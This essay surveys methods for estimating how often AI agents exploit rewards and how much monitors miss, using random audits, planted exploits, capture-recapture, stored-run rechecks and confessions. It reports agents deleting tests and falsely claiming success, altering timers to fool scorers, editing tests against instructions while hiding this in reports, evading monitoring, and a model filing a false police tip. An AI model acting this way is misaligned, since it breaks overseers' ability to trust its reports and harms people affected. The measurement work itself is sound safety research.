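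Systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety evaluations at OpenAI with similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations, though one would expect recognizing a test to improve their behavior. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

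Anthropic publishes related figures in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated audit linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for hardly estimating how much this awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. Without those estimates, nobody can say whether the awareness makes the test results too high or too low.

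### Rates from real use

Rates from ordinary work are lower, but they measure different things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organization that published the work. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. If no session contained both, about 4% contained one or the other. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Most ordinary sessions have no score to exploit, so a false report of success is probably the nearest equivalent.

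Developers' own figures can look far smaller. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If a session has 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could affect 2% of sessions. The figures also include only detected cases, so the true rates could differ.

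The same summary gives a rate of 18–25% for destructive actions in tests that began with text the evaluators supplied. Destructive actions are a different behavior, but the comparison shows how much two figures for one model can differ when one comes from ordinary traffic and the other from tests designed to provoke the behavior.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) gives examples but no rate. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a web tool's limits. Working around a restriction to finish a task is close to reward exploitation, while submitting the form was more a failure of judgment. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world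 impact.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

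Anyone calculating a rate for July at the end of August would have counted that run as harmless, even though the complete record already existed. Detected rates for recent periods of AI activity can therefore rise as developers recheck their logs, just as retraction rates for recent papers rise as readers find more problems.

An earlier investigation shows how a search can miss cases by leaving out the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The search for relevant transcripts had missed a set that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and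 found the same four cases and no others as severe.

Dividing cases by transcripts gives about 21 per million for the first scan and 0.008 for the second. The rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the number of known cases rose. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was unlikely or impossible, so neither rate is a useful estimate of how often Claude would break in when it could.

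Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate from a single security exercise. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. With only 43 runs, chance alone allows a true rate of roughly 11–35% on that exercise, and the rate may not apply to other tasks.

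### When the detected rate falls

Newer models often have lower detected rates. Gabor and colleagues report that Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 1% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks that Anthropic chose because they invite exploitation. If the classifier produced no false positives and caught 80% of exploits by both models, the true rate fell from 17.5% to 1.25%. But if it caught only 10% of the newer model's exploits, that model's true rate would be 10%.

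In this case the improvement is probably real. Failures on hidden tests, which don't depend on a classifier recognizing the exploit, also fell, from 5% to 1%. Gabor and colleagues also found no exploitation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their own runs. But hidden tests miss partial shortcuts that happen to pass, and Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's percentages cover all runs or only those that passed the visible tests.

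Even a real fall in exploitation on a fixed set of problems may not carry over to other work. A more capable model can solve more of the problems honestly, so it has less reason to exploit them. Gabor and colleagues found that exploitation by Anthropic's reasoning models declined as the models improved, but they couldn't rule out that it had moved to harder tasks. The games that Roth and colleagues made harder give this possibility some support.

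Training a model to avoid whatever a monitor flags can also lower the monitor's sensitivity, because the exploits that remain will tend to be those it doesn't recognize. The number of flags will fall too, and sensitivity figures measured on an older model will no longer apply. Sensitivity can't fall in this way for a planted exploit that software records automatically. A lower rate then means the model used that exploit less often, though it may be using others that nobody planted.

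## Using random audits and known test cases to estimate hidden AI exploitation

To estimate how often AI systems exploit their rewards in ordinary work, a developer has to know how much exploitation its monitors miss. Researchers on doping, tax evasion and research misconduct have studied the same problem using random audits, known cases, rechecks and comparisons between examiners. Statisticians have begun to adapt these tools to AI judges. Few of their papers deal with reward exploitation, so much of what follows about it is inference, including the invented examples and the costs.

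### Random audits

A developer can randomly sample runs from everything its systems did in a month and have people examine them in depth. This is easier than auditing taxpayers, who may ignore the notice or lose their receipts, because a stored run is always available and a second examiner can review exactly the same evidence. But examiners still miss exploits, so an audit that finds nothing is easy to misread.

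Suppose that examiners read 1,000 random runs, raise no false alarms and find no exploitation. The chance that any one run contains an exploit they would catch is πs, the true prevalence times their sensitivity. The chance of finding nothing is therefore

(1 − πs)^1000.

This drops below 5% once πs exceeds 0.3%. If the examiners catch every exploit, we can be 95% confident that the true prevalence is below 0.3%. If they catch only 30% of exploits, the same result is consistent with a prevalence of up to 1%. For n runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/(ns).

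| Runs examined, none with a finding | Upper limit if sensitivity is 100% | If 30% | If 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A detector's sensitivity can be so low that a clean result is no evidence of low prevalence. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations. If the gate caught every defect, that result would put the share of faulty conversations below about 3%, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate missed all of them, so its sensitivity to such defects could be anything from zero to about 13%, and if it is zero, the clean result puts no upper limit on prevalence.

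The gate failed mostly because its designers had not connected it to the notes of the AI judge that scored the conversations. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A developer could find a fault like this by running a handful of known failures through the gate.

Reading 1,000 runs in depth, at an hour each, would occupy one person for about half a year. A monitor can reduce the work without anyone having to trust it. Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 10,000 runs. People check 100 of the flagged runs and 500 of the other 9,700, chosen at random within each group. They confirm exploitation in 60 of the flagged runs and five of the unflagged ones. Scaling up gives 180 + 97 = 277 exploits, or 2.8% of all runs, with a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. A single random sample would need about 1,300 runs,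 instead of 600, for the same precision.

The same audit also measures the monitor's sensitivity to natural exploits, since the monitor caught an estimated 180 of 277, or 65%. That figure is rough because it depends on only five discoveries. Sampling error alone means the unflagged runs could contain between about 30 and 225 exploits, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 85%.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend a more general version of this audit as the default whenever there is a budget for human checks. A statistical model first predicts the probability m that a run succeeded, partly from an AI judge's verdict. If people examine the run, they learn the truth Y, which is 1 or 0, and the run counts as

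m + (Y − m)/φ,

where φ is the run's chance of selection. Every other run simply counts as m. The average over all runs is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because each examined run also corrects for the unexamined runs it represents. In a simulation with four agents, this method had a bias of less than 0.3 percentage points. Correcting the judge with one fixed pair of error rates produced a bias of up to 24.5 points.

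Auditors also tend to check their results as they go, and may stop once the answer looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate throughout in only 53.5% of the audits. A method designed for repeated checking succeeded in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. Its guarantee applies to one unchanging agent on independently drawn tasks, so an update to the agent would mean restarting the audit.

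Human examiners make mistakes too. In one batch of conversations with the ordering agent, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems. Others then tried to refute them. They could not refute 85, and they found that 22 were errors by a reviewer or the AI judge. A developer who skipped this check would count some honest runs as exploits.

Random audits are useful even when a developer has already searched its records carefully. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) includes 103 natural examples of reward exploitation, which researchers found by looking for abnormal scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using AI classifiers. Another 8,229 runs had raised no suspicion, and nobody read them thoroughly. Based on the runs that people did review, METR expects about 6% of the 8,229 to be mislabeled, or nearly 500 runs. Many of those may involve milder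 behavior, such as giving up early. METR warns against treating the dataset's frequencies as rates of misbehavior.

### Planted exploits as a test of monitors

Tax auditors and drug testers rarely have cases where they already know the truth, but AI developers can create them by planting exploits. Roth and colleagues log every use of a planted exploit to compare models. They don't propose it, but developers could also use the same logs to test monitors. A developer would give a monitor the transcripts without the logs and count how many of the logged exploits it flags. The developer would then measure the false-positive rate on runs with no logged exploit, after checking those runs for exploits that nobody planted.

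Suppose that the monitor catches 60% of the planted exploits and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. In ordinary work it flags 3%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives

(0.03 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01) = 3.4%.

But if the monitor catches only 20% of natural exploits, the true prevalence is

(0.03 − 0.01)/(0.20 − 0.01) = 10.5%.

The monitor flags 3% of runs in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the flags which answer is right.

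The test set can contain a different share of exploits than ordinary work does. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on auditing with AI judges, requires only that the examples be representative within each class. Half the test runs can contain exploits, as long as those exploits resemble natural ones and the honest runs resemble ordinary honest work. The paper also warns against relying on a judge's overall accuracy. If 3% of runs contain an exploit, a monitor that never flags anything is 97% accurate.

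How many test cases would a developer need? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. With n ordinary runs, m₀ honest test runs and m₁ known exploits, it is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)².

In the example above, with 10,000 ordinary runs and 200 test runs of each kind, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points on an estimate of 3.4%. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. Adding more known exploits would therefore hardly help, but raising the number of honest test runs to 2,000 would cut the standard error to 0.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

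With too few cases, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 study, measured how often AI models recommended items missing from a catalog. For one film catalog, it estimated its judge's error rate from only three human-labeled examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Examples of known exploitation also become scarce as models improve. The 12 models that Roth and colleagues tested used a planted exploit in 17.2% of game sequences, so collecting 200 examples would take about 1,160 sequences. At a rate of 1%, it would take 20,000. The developer could instead instruct the model to cheat, but METR found that prompted misbehavior is often obvious, so testing the monitor on it would make the monitor look better than it is.

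Training a monitor on known exploits doesn't reliably prepare it for unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training made the model better at telling exploits from honest work on five of the six datasets, but clearly worse on the other.

The correction most often fails because sensitivity changes from one setting to another. If the false-positive rate is right but the test cases are too easy, the estimate equals the true prevalence multiplied by

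(sensitivity to natural cases − f)/(sensitivity to test cases − f).

In the example, that factor is 0.19/0.59, so the estimate is about a third of the true figure. Ameur and colleagues derive a general version that also covers errors in the false-positive rate. They cite an earlier analysis of three AI judges on web tasks. The judges recognized 84–88% of genuine successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% in the longest third, though length may not be the only cause of the drop.

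Sensitivity can also depend on the model being monitored. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a 2026 study of models trained to exploit rewards, the monitor Claude Haiku 4.5 had no access to the models' reasoning. On one set of programming tasks, it caught 86% of one model's exploits but only 61% of those by a group of other models. On a second set, the differences mostly disappeared when the researchers compared the models on 70 tasks that all of them had exploited, which suggests that the differences came mainly from which tasks each model exploited. Matching test cases to the tasks in ordinary work might therefore remove much of the error.

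Matching takes a lot of data. Ameur and colleagues sorted simulated runs into 48 groups by length, kind of task and use of tools, and required at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures in each group. The groups that met this requirement covered only 21% of the runs they wanted to assess with 600 labeled runs, and 81% with 4,800.

Reusing one set of test cases for every new model would take much less work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same from model to model. Researchers often can't verify that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, measured a classifier's error rates on 164 labeled pairs of comments and used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. None of the labeled pairs had two human-written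 comments, so the researchers call their assumption about such pairs "plausible but untested".

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined how the errors of AI judges change between versions of an agent. Of the four judges tested, Claude Opus 5.5 was the least affected when error rates measured on one version were applied to another, but the resulting error was still 5.2 percentage points. If an agent exploits 3% of its tasks, an error of that size would be larger than the rate being estimated.

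A developer who doesn't know a monitor's sensitivity to natural exploits can at least report a range for prevalence. In the example, a sensitivity between 20% and 60% gives a prevalence between 3.4% and 10.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with many verdicts from an AI judge, while placing limits on the judge's errors. This makes better use of scarce labels, but someone still has to justify the limits.

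### Several monitors on one run

The IRS usually has only one examiner's findings for each return, so it must infer each examiner's skill by comparing examiners who saw different returns. An AI developer can give the same run to many monitors and see where they agree. The developer can then use capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals.

Suppose that monitor A finds 60 exploits, monitor B finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. A found 20 of B's 40, so it seems to catch half of all exploits. Its 60 would then be half of the total, which gives

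60 × 40/20 = 120.

The monitors found 80 different exploits between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 40.

People have to check the flagged runs before estimating the total, because false positives inflate the estimate. If each monitor also flagged 20 honest runs that the other didn't, the estimate would be 80 × 60/20, or 240. Checking the 120 runs that either monitor flagged would take far less time than reading 1,000 at random.

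The calculation also assumes that an exploit caught by one monitor is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. This assumption fails when some exploits are harder to recognize than others. In the table, each monitor catches 80% of the obvious exploits and 10% of the subtle ones, and the monitors are independent within each group.

| Kind of exploit | True number | A finds | B finds | Both find |
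|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 90 | 65 |

The estimate is 90 × 90/65, or about 125, but the true number is 200. The monitors often agree because both are good at finding obvious exploits, so the formula overestimates their overall sensitivity. If there were another 100 exploits that neither monitor could detect, the estimate would still be about 125.

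The estimate can also be too high. If monitor A checks only changes to test files and monitor B checks only for false claims in final reports, they may rarely find the same exploits. If they had five in common instead of 20, the estimate in the original example would be 480. A developer can treat the result as a lower bound only if there is reason to think that the monitors tend to catch the same cases.

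Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared such estimates with data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no capture–recapture model was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

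AI judges may be less independent than human inspectors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so nine judges provided about as much information as

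9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6. Kohli's questions have nothing to do with reward exploitation, where models might share fewer mistakes or more.

Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 confident errors by a specialized decision model and put the same questions to language models. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected. This may be because the wording of the grading criteria pointed to a different answer from the human label, and every model followed the wording.

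Three monitors are in principle enough to estimate prevalence without human checks. Two monitors provide only three numbers, the shares of runs flagged by A alone, by B alone and by both. But there are five unknowns, the prevalence and each monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Three monitors provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues prove that three are enough if all of them beat chance and their errors are independent among runs of the same kind with the same true outcome. Capture–recapture needs only two because people have already removed the false positives.

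Shared errors also undermine this method. When Ameur and colleagues made three simulated judges' errors increasingly dependent, the estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that included human checks of a random 10% of runs stayed within about one point on average. The researchers recommend using a panel of judges as a secondary analysis, with a range for how dependent the judges' errors might be. That range has to come from outside evidence, because it can't be determined from the judges' verdicts alone.

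Asking one LLM the same question several times is even less informative. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a standard statistical model that treats repeated answers as independent. Across 42 settings, its 95% intervals never contained the LLM's actual rate of false acceptances, and it underestimated the total error every time. After allowing for correlation between the answers, the intervals contained the actual rate 90% of the time on balanced data. But this adjustment does not correct for an error the LLM makes every time.

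Several monitors may be most useful when they rely on different kinds of evidence. A developer could compare the exploits found by hidden tests, a log of file changes, a human specialist and a model that reads transcripts. These monitors would be less likely to miss the same exploits, though the developer would still have to check that their findings don't overlap too little. Running more monitors is fairly cheap, and most of the cost is in confirming what they flag.

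### Re-examining stored runs

Anti-doping bodies can retest a urine sample only a few times, and they often choose which athletes to retest. An AI developer can re-examine the records of every run with each new monitor, because checking a record doesn't use it up. The AI system also can't have tailored an old run to avoid a monitor that didn't exist yet.

On a reviewed set of runs, METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward exploitation, with a false-positive rate of 5%. In actual evaluations, however, monitors missed a few obvious cases that researchers found by other means. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero and reported that the agent had not tampered with timers.

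A developer could make such discoveries systematic by setting aside a random sample of, say, 1,000 runs and re-examining it every year. If the original monitor found 12 exploits and later reviews confirm another 18, then at least 3% of the sampled runs contained exploitation, and the monitor's sensitivity was at most 40% (12/30). No source has proposed exactly this schedule for AI, but it would avoid the selection problem in the Olympic retests.

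New facts about past tasks can be as useful for finding exploitation as better monitors. If a developer learns that a file containing the answers was readable during some tasks, it can search every stored run for commands that opened the file, including runs that seemed flawless. Banks' disclosures about secret accounts helped tax researchers similarly.

However, the developer must have kept the right evidence. A transcript may not show what was in a file the agent later deleted or what a website looked like at the time. Rules on customer data may also require the developer to delete some runs, and if those differ from the rest, the remaining sample is no longer representative.

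Repeated searches also produce false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. In an archive of a million runs, that rate would flag nearly 50,000 honest runs for checking. Re-examining a fixed random sample keeps the number of false alarms manageable, but searching the whole archive makes more sense for rare and serious incidents.

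A monitor's sensitivity measured on last year's model may not hold for this year's, so the sample has to be renewed. The best estimate of how much the monitor misses will always be somewhat out of date.

### Exploits that nobody can recognize

Some exploits might fool every available examiner. For example, an AI system asked to explain an experimental result could give a plausible but false analysis that users, specialists and monitors all accept. Examiners in a random audit would count that run as honest. Capture–recapture wouldn't help, because the run would appear on nobody's list. Designers could plant convincing errors and measure how many examiners they fooled, but only for errors that someone had managed to invent.

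A stronger monitor doesn't necessarily catch more exploits. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 study, tested monitors that read the written reasoning of models trained on flawed rewards. The monitors' worst failures were missed exploits, and replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one brought only modest gains on average. In one task, where the exploit involved bias about a model's identity, the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weak one because the models rarely mentioned this bias in their reasoning.

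A check that doesn't depend on reading can sometimes expose such cases. Prasad and colleagues kept a test set hidden from their agents. In tasks scored by accuracy, scores dropped on the hidden set by a median of 25 percentage points for runs the judges considered exploitation, and by 0.5 for the others. The judges had seen those scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. But it does show that a result can look good on one set of data and fail on another, even if the program itself seems reasonable. Many everyday tasks have no hidden answer to check the result against.

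The data place no upper limit on exploitation in runs that nobody can check. Ameur and colleagues report a range for success rates, which pose the same problem. In one example, 44.5% of all runs were known successes and another 20% could not be assessed, so the true success rate lay between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was 52.5%, while extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range. Similarly, if 3% of all runs were confirmed exploits and nobody could check another 20%, the possible range would be 3–23%, even if examiners made no errors in the other runs.

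A lower bound can still be useful. If examiners confirm exploitation in 30 of 1,000 random runs, we can be confident that the true prevalence is at least 2%, however many cases they missed. That would refute a claim that the system exploits fewer than 1% of its tasks. The confirmed cases would also show the developer which flaws to repair first.

A lower bound based on flagged cases is only as reliable as the checks that confirm them. In the study of 8,600 real coding sessions, Zhang and colleagues at Transluce concentrated on avoiding false positives. They spot-checked sessions the judge had flagged as severe and had a second model argue against each verdict. They also compared the judge with a small set of human labels, but put most of their effort into the flagged cases. The rates of about 2% for each behavior are therefore better evidence of the minimum prevalence than of the total.

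Lower bounds are much less useful for comparing models. If examiners confirm exploitation in 3% of one model's runs and 1% of another's, the second model may exploit less often or may be harder to catch. Ameur and colleagues would rank two models only if the lowest possible rate for one exceeded the highest possible rate for the other, and a count of confirmed cases can't establish that highest rate.

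Testing the monitor each year on newly planted exploits by the current model would help to show whether a fall in detected exploitation reflects less exploitation or a less sensitive monitor, at least for the kinds of exploit the developer knows how to plant.

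## Asking AI systems about their own exploitation

A developer can also ask an AI system whether it exploited its reward. Survey researchers question athletes because they have no record of what each athlete took, but an AI developer usually has the whole record of a run. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it reveals something a monitor would miss or takes fewer resources than monitoring.

Randomized response suits people who know what they did but keep quiet for fear of being identified. They also have to follow the instructions and trust a random device that the researcher can't see, and enough of them must answer independently for chance to average out. AI systems often seem to know what they did, but they meet the other conditions poorly.

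### What agents know about their exploits

Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of awareness in the 681 runs that both of their judges had labeled as exploitation. They used another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to categorize what the agents had written during their runs, and did not question the agents themselves.

| What the agent's own text contains | Share of 681 runs |
|---|---|
| The shortcut, presented as a successful method | 42.7% |
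| Doubts about whether the method is valid | 16.6% |
| Only general remarks about overfitting or generalization | 33.0% |
| No sign of awareness | 6.8% |
| No usable text | 0.9% |

In 59.3% of the runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method. But most of these agents treated the shortcut as a good idea. An agent that reports "averaging each user's past values works best" has described its exploit accurately, but might still answer "no" if asked whether it had cheated. Similarly, far more of the Ugandan academics surveyed reported specific acts than admitted to "falsifying" data.

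Explicitly banning shortcuts changed what agents wrote more than what they did. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of runs in which the same agent exploited the same data with and without the ban. With the ban, the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%.

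Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what agents knew with what they told the user. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks modeled on ImpossibleBench, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

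In 240 runs, two Claude models never edited the tests or fitted their code to the faulty test. The other five models did so in 467 of 600 runs. Two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognized the conflict in 97% of those 467 runs, but that its final report clearly explained the conflict in only 30%. The last column of the table shows the rate one would get by counting clear explanations.

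| Model | Runs with exploitation | Share of those clearly explained | Rate based on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% | 19% |

Anyone relying on the reports would conclude that Kimi was the worst offender and Gemini was as honest as the Claude models. The agents wrote these reports without being asked directly about shortcuts, and a direct question might have revealed more.

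### Why anonymity offers a model little protection

A doping athlete who answers a randomized-response survey can expect to escape punishment, because the researcher learns only the group's rate. When a developer surveys many runs of one model, the group's rate is that model's own rate. If the survey shows that 5% of runs exploited their reward, the developer can retrain the model, which changes every future run, without knowing which runs did it. This is like asking one athlete the same question about 1,000 different days. The total would show how often that athlete doped, even though no single answer would be an admission.

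It is unclear whether models keep quiet out of anything like fear. Ozer and Nti found that 35% of the runs with exploitation included reasoning about whether a grader or auditor would notice. They also told agents in half of the runs that a human auditor would review every file change. With this notice, exploitation fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi, but hardly changed for the other three models. The main planned test of the notice was not statistically significant, and the comparisons between models were exploratory. Even if the effect is real, it shows that some models behave differently when they expect an audit, not that they would admit more if they felt safe.

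A model also can't roll a die in private. If it runs a program to get a random number, the developer's log records the result. If it picks a number in its written reasoning, the developer can often read that too, and the model's choices may not follow the stated odds. The developer could promise not to look, but the model couldn't verify that.

The runs are also not independent. When 1,000 athletes decide separately whether to lie, some will probably tell the truth. But runs of one model share the same dispositions, so a model that tends to deny something may deny it every time, however many runs the developer surveys.

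### Experiments with indirect questions

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried several indirect methods in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of twelve AI model configurations from six developers across nine benchmarks. They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objected, and compared its prediction with its measured behavior. Direct questions often produced flat denials. On a benchmark of misuse under pressure, every model answered zero, so surveying more models would not have helped.

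The models still denied exploitation when they were promised anonymity or asked in the third person. A list experiment, also called the item count technique, also found nothing where direct questions had failed. Randomized response worked for one model on one benchmark. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with its behavior, but the researchers first needed other data to learn which answers indicated exploitation. The information came from how often the model chose the noncommittal answer, not from honest admissions.

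Changing the wording was just as unreliable. A prompt that used slang and said that models do this all the time ended one model's denials and brought its answers closer to its behavior, but it failed on the others. Prompts that pushed models toward admission generally made their answers less accurate, so the assumption that more admissions mean more accurate answers fails here too.

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports more success with a list experiment, though about opinions rather than behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 each counted how many statements they agreed with in a list of four plain facts and falsehoods. They did this 100 times, then 100 more with a sensitive statement added, such as that torture can sometimes be justified. The average count rose for Claude and Gemini on all four sensitive topics, and for GPT-5 only on mass surveillance. When asked directly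 for a yes or no, Claude endorsed none of the four sensitive statements, while Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed only the one on surveillance.

As a control, which most human surveys of this kind lack, Chupilkin added the false statement that the Sun rises in the west. The counts didn't change, so a longer list doesn't raise them by itself. But a model that handles an absurd statement reliably may still count a debatable one inconsistently. Because an opinion has no recorded true answer, we can't tell whether the list revealed hidden approval or just changed how the models answered. The 100 answers are also repeated draws from one model under one prompt, not 100 independent respondents, as Chupilkin acknowledges.

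### Questions about tendencies and about other models

Direct questions about a model's general tendencies are also uninformative. Blandfort and Pawar measured how well various predictions matched the situations that led a model to misbehave.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the actual test questions | 0.24 |
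| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to describe AI assistants in general and to contain no special information about the model answering. A developer would learn more about a model by measuring how other models behave than by asking it. On the benchmark for reward exploitation, a model's actual behavior had a correlation of 0.02 with its own predictions and 0.89 with the measured behavior of other models.

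Models also predicted bad behavior more readily when asked about AI agents in general, but their predictions weren't reliably more accurate. Given only a description of reward exploitation, models put their own rate 2 percentage points too low on average, and the rate for AI agents in general 31 points above what the researchers measured. Explaining that exploitation meant picking a wrong answer for points led some models to deny exploitation, and one model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero.

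A model's choices in hypothetical scenarios can mislead in the same way. Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 workplace dilemmas that offered an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut, yet it exploited 86% of the programming tasks.

Researchers asked about colleagues can draw on what they have seen or heard, but a model asked about another model by name usually has no such experience. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about each other by name on the misuse benchmark, the models gave the same flat denials whichever model was named. If the developer supplies the other model's transcript, the respondent has evidence, but it is then acting as a monitor and can make the same errors as one. It might also be lenient toward models from its own developer. Prasad and colleagues tested their two judges for this and found differences of at most 2.5 percentage points, which could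 be due to chance.

### Training models to confess

A developer can remove the penalty for an admission instead of hiding who made it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that the model writes after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. These terms are more generous than those the IRS offered people with secret foreign accounts, because the model keeps all the reward it gained from the exploit.

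OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all answers, so calculating the confession's sensitivity (the share of violations confessed) also requires knowing how often the model broke instructions. The sensitivity would be 91% if the model broke them in half of its answers (1 − 0.044/0.5), but only 56% if it broke them in a tenth.

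Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training a model to confess need not teach it to deceive the confession's judge, because the truth is usually easier to defend. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Exploiting the grader has a higher expected reward than honest work. Afterward, a false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but in an honest one the model can point to the line of code that tricked the tests. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the honest confession has the higher expected reward.

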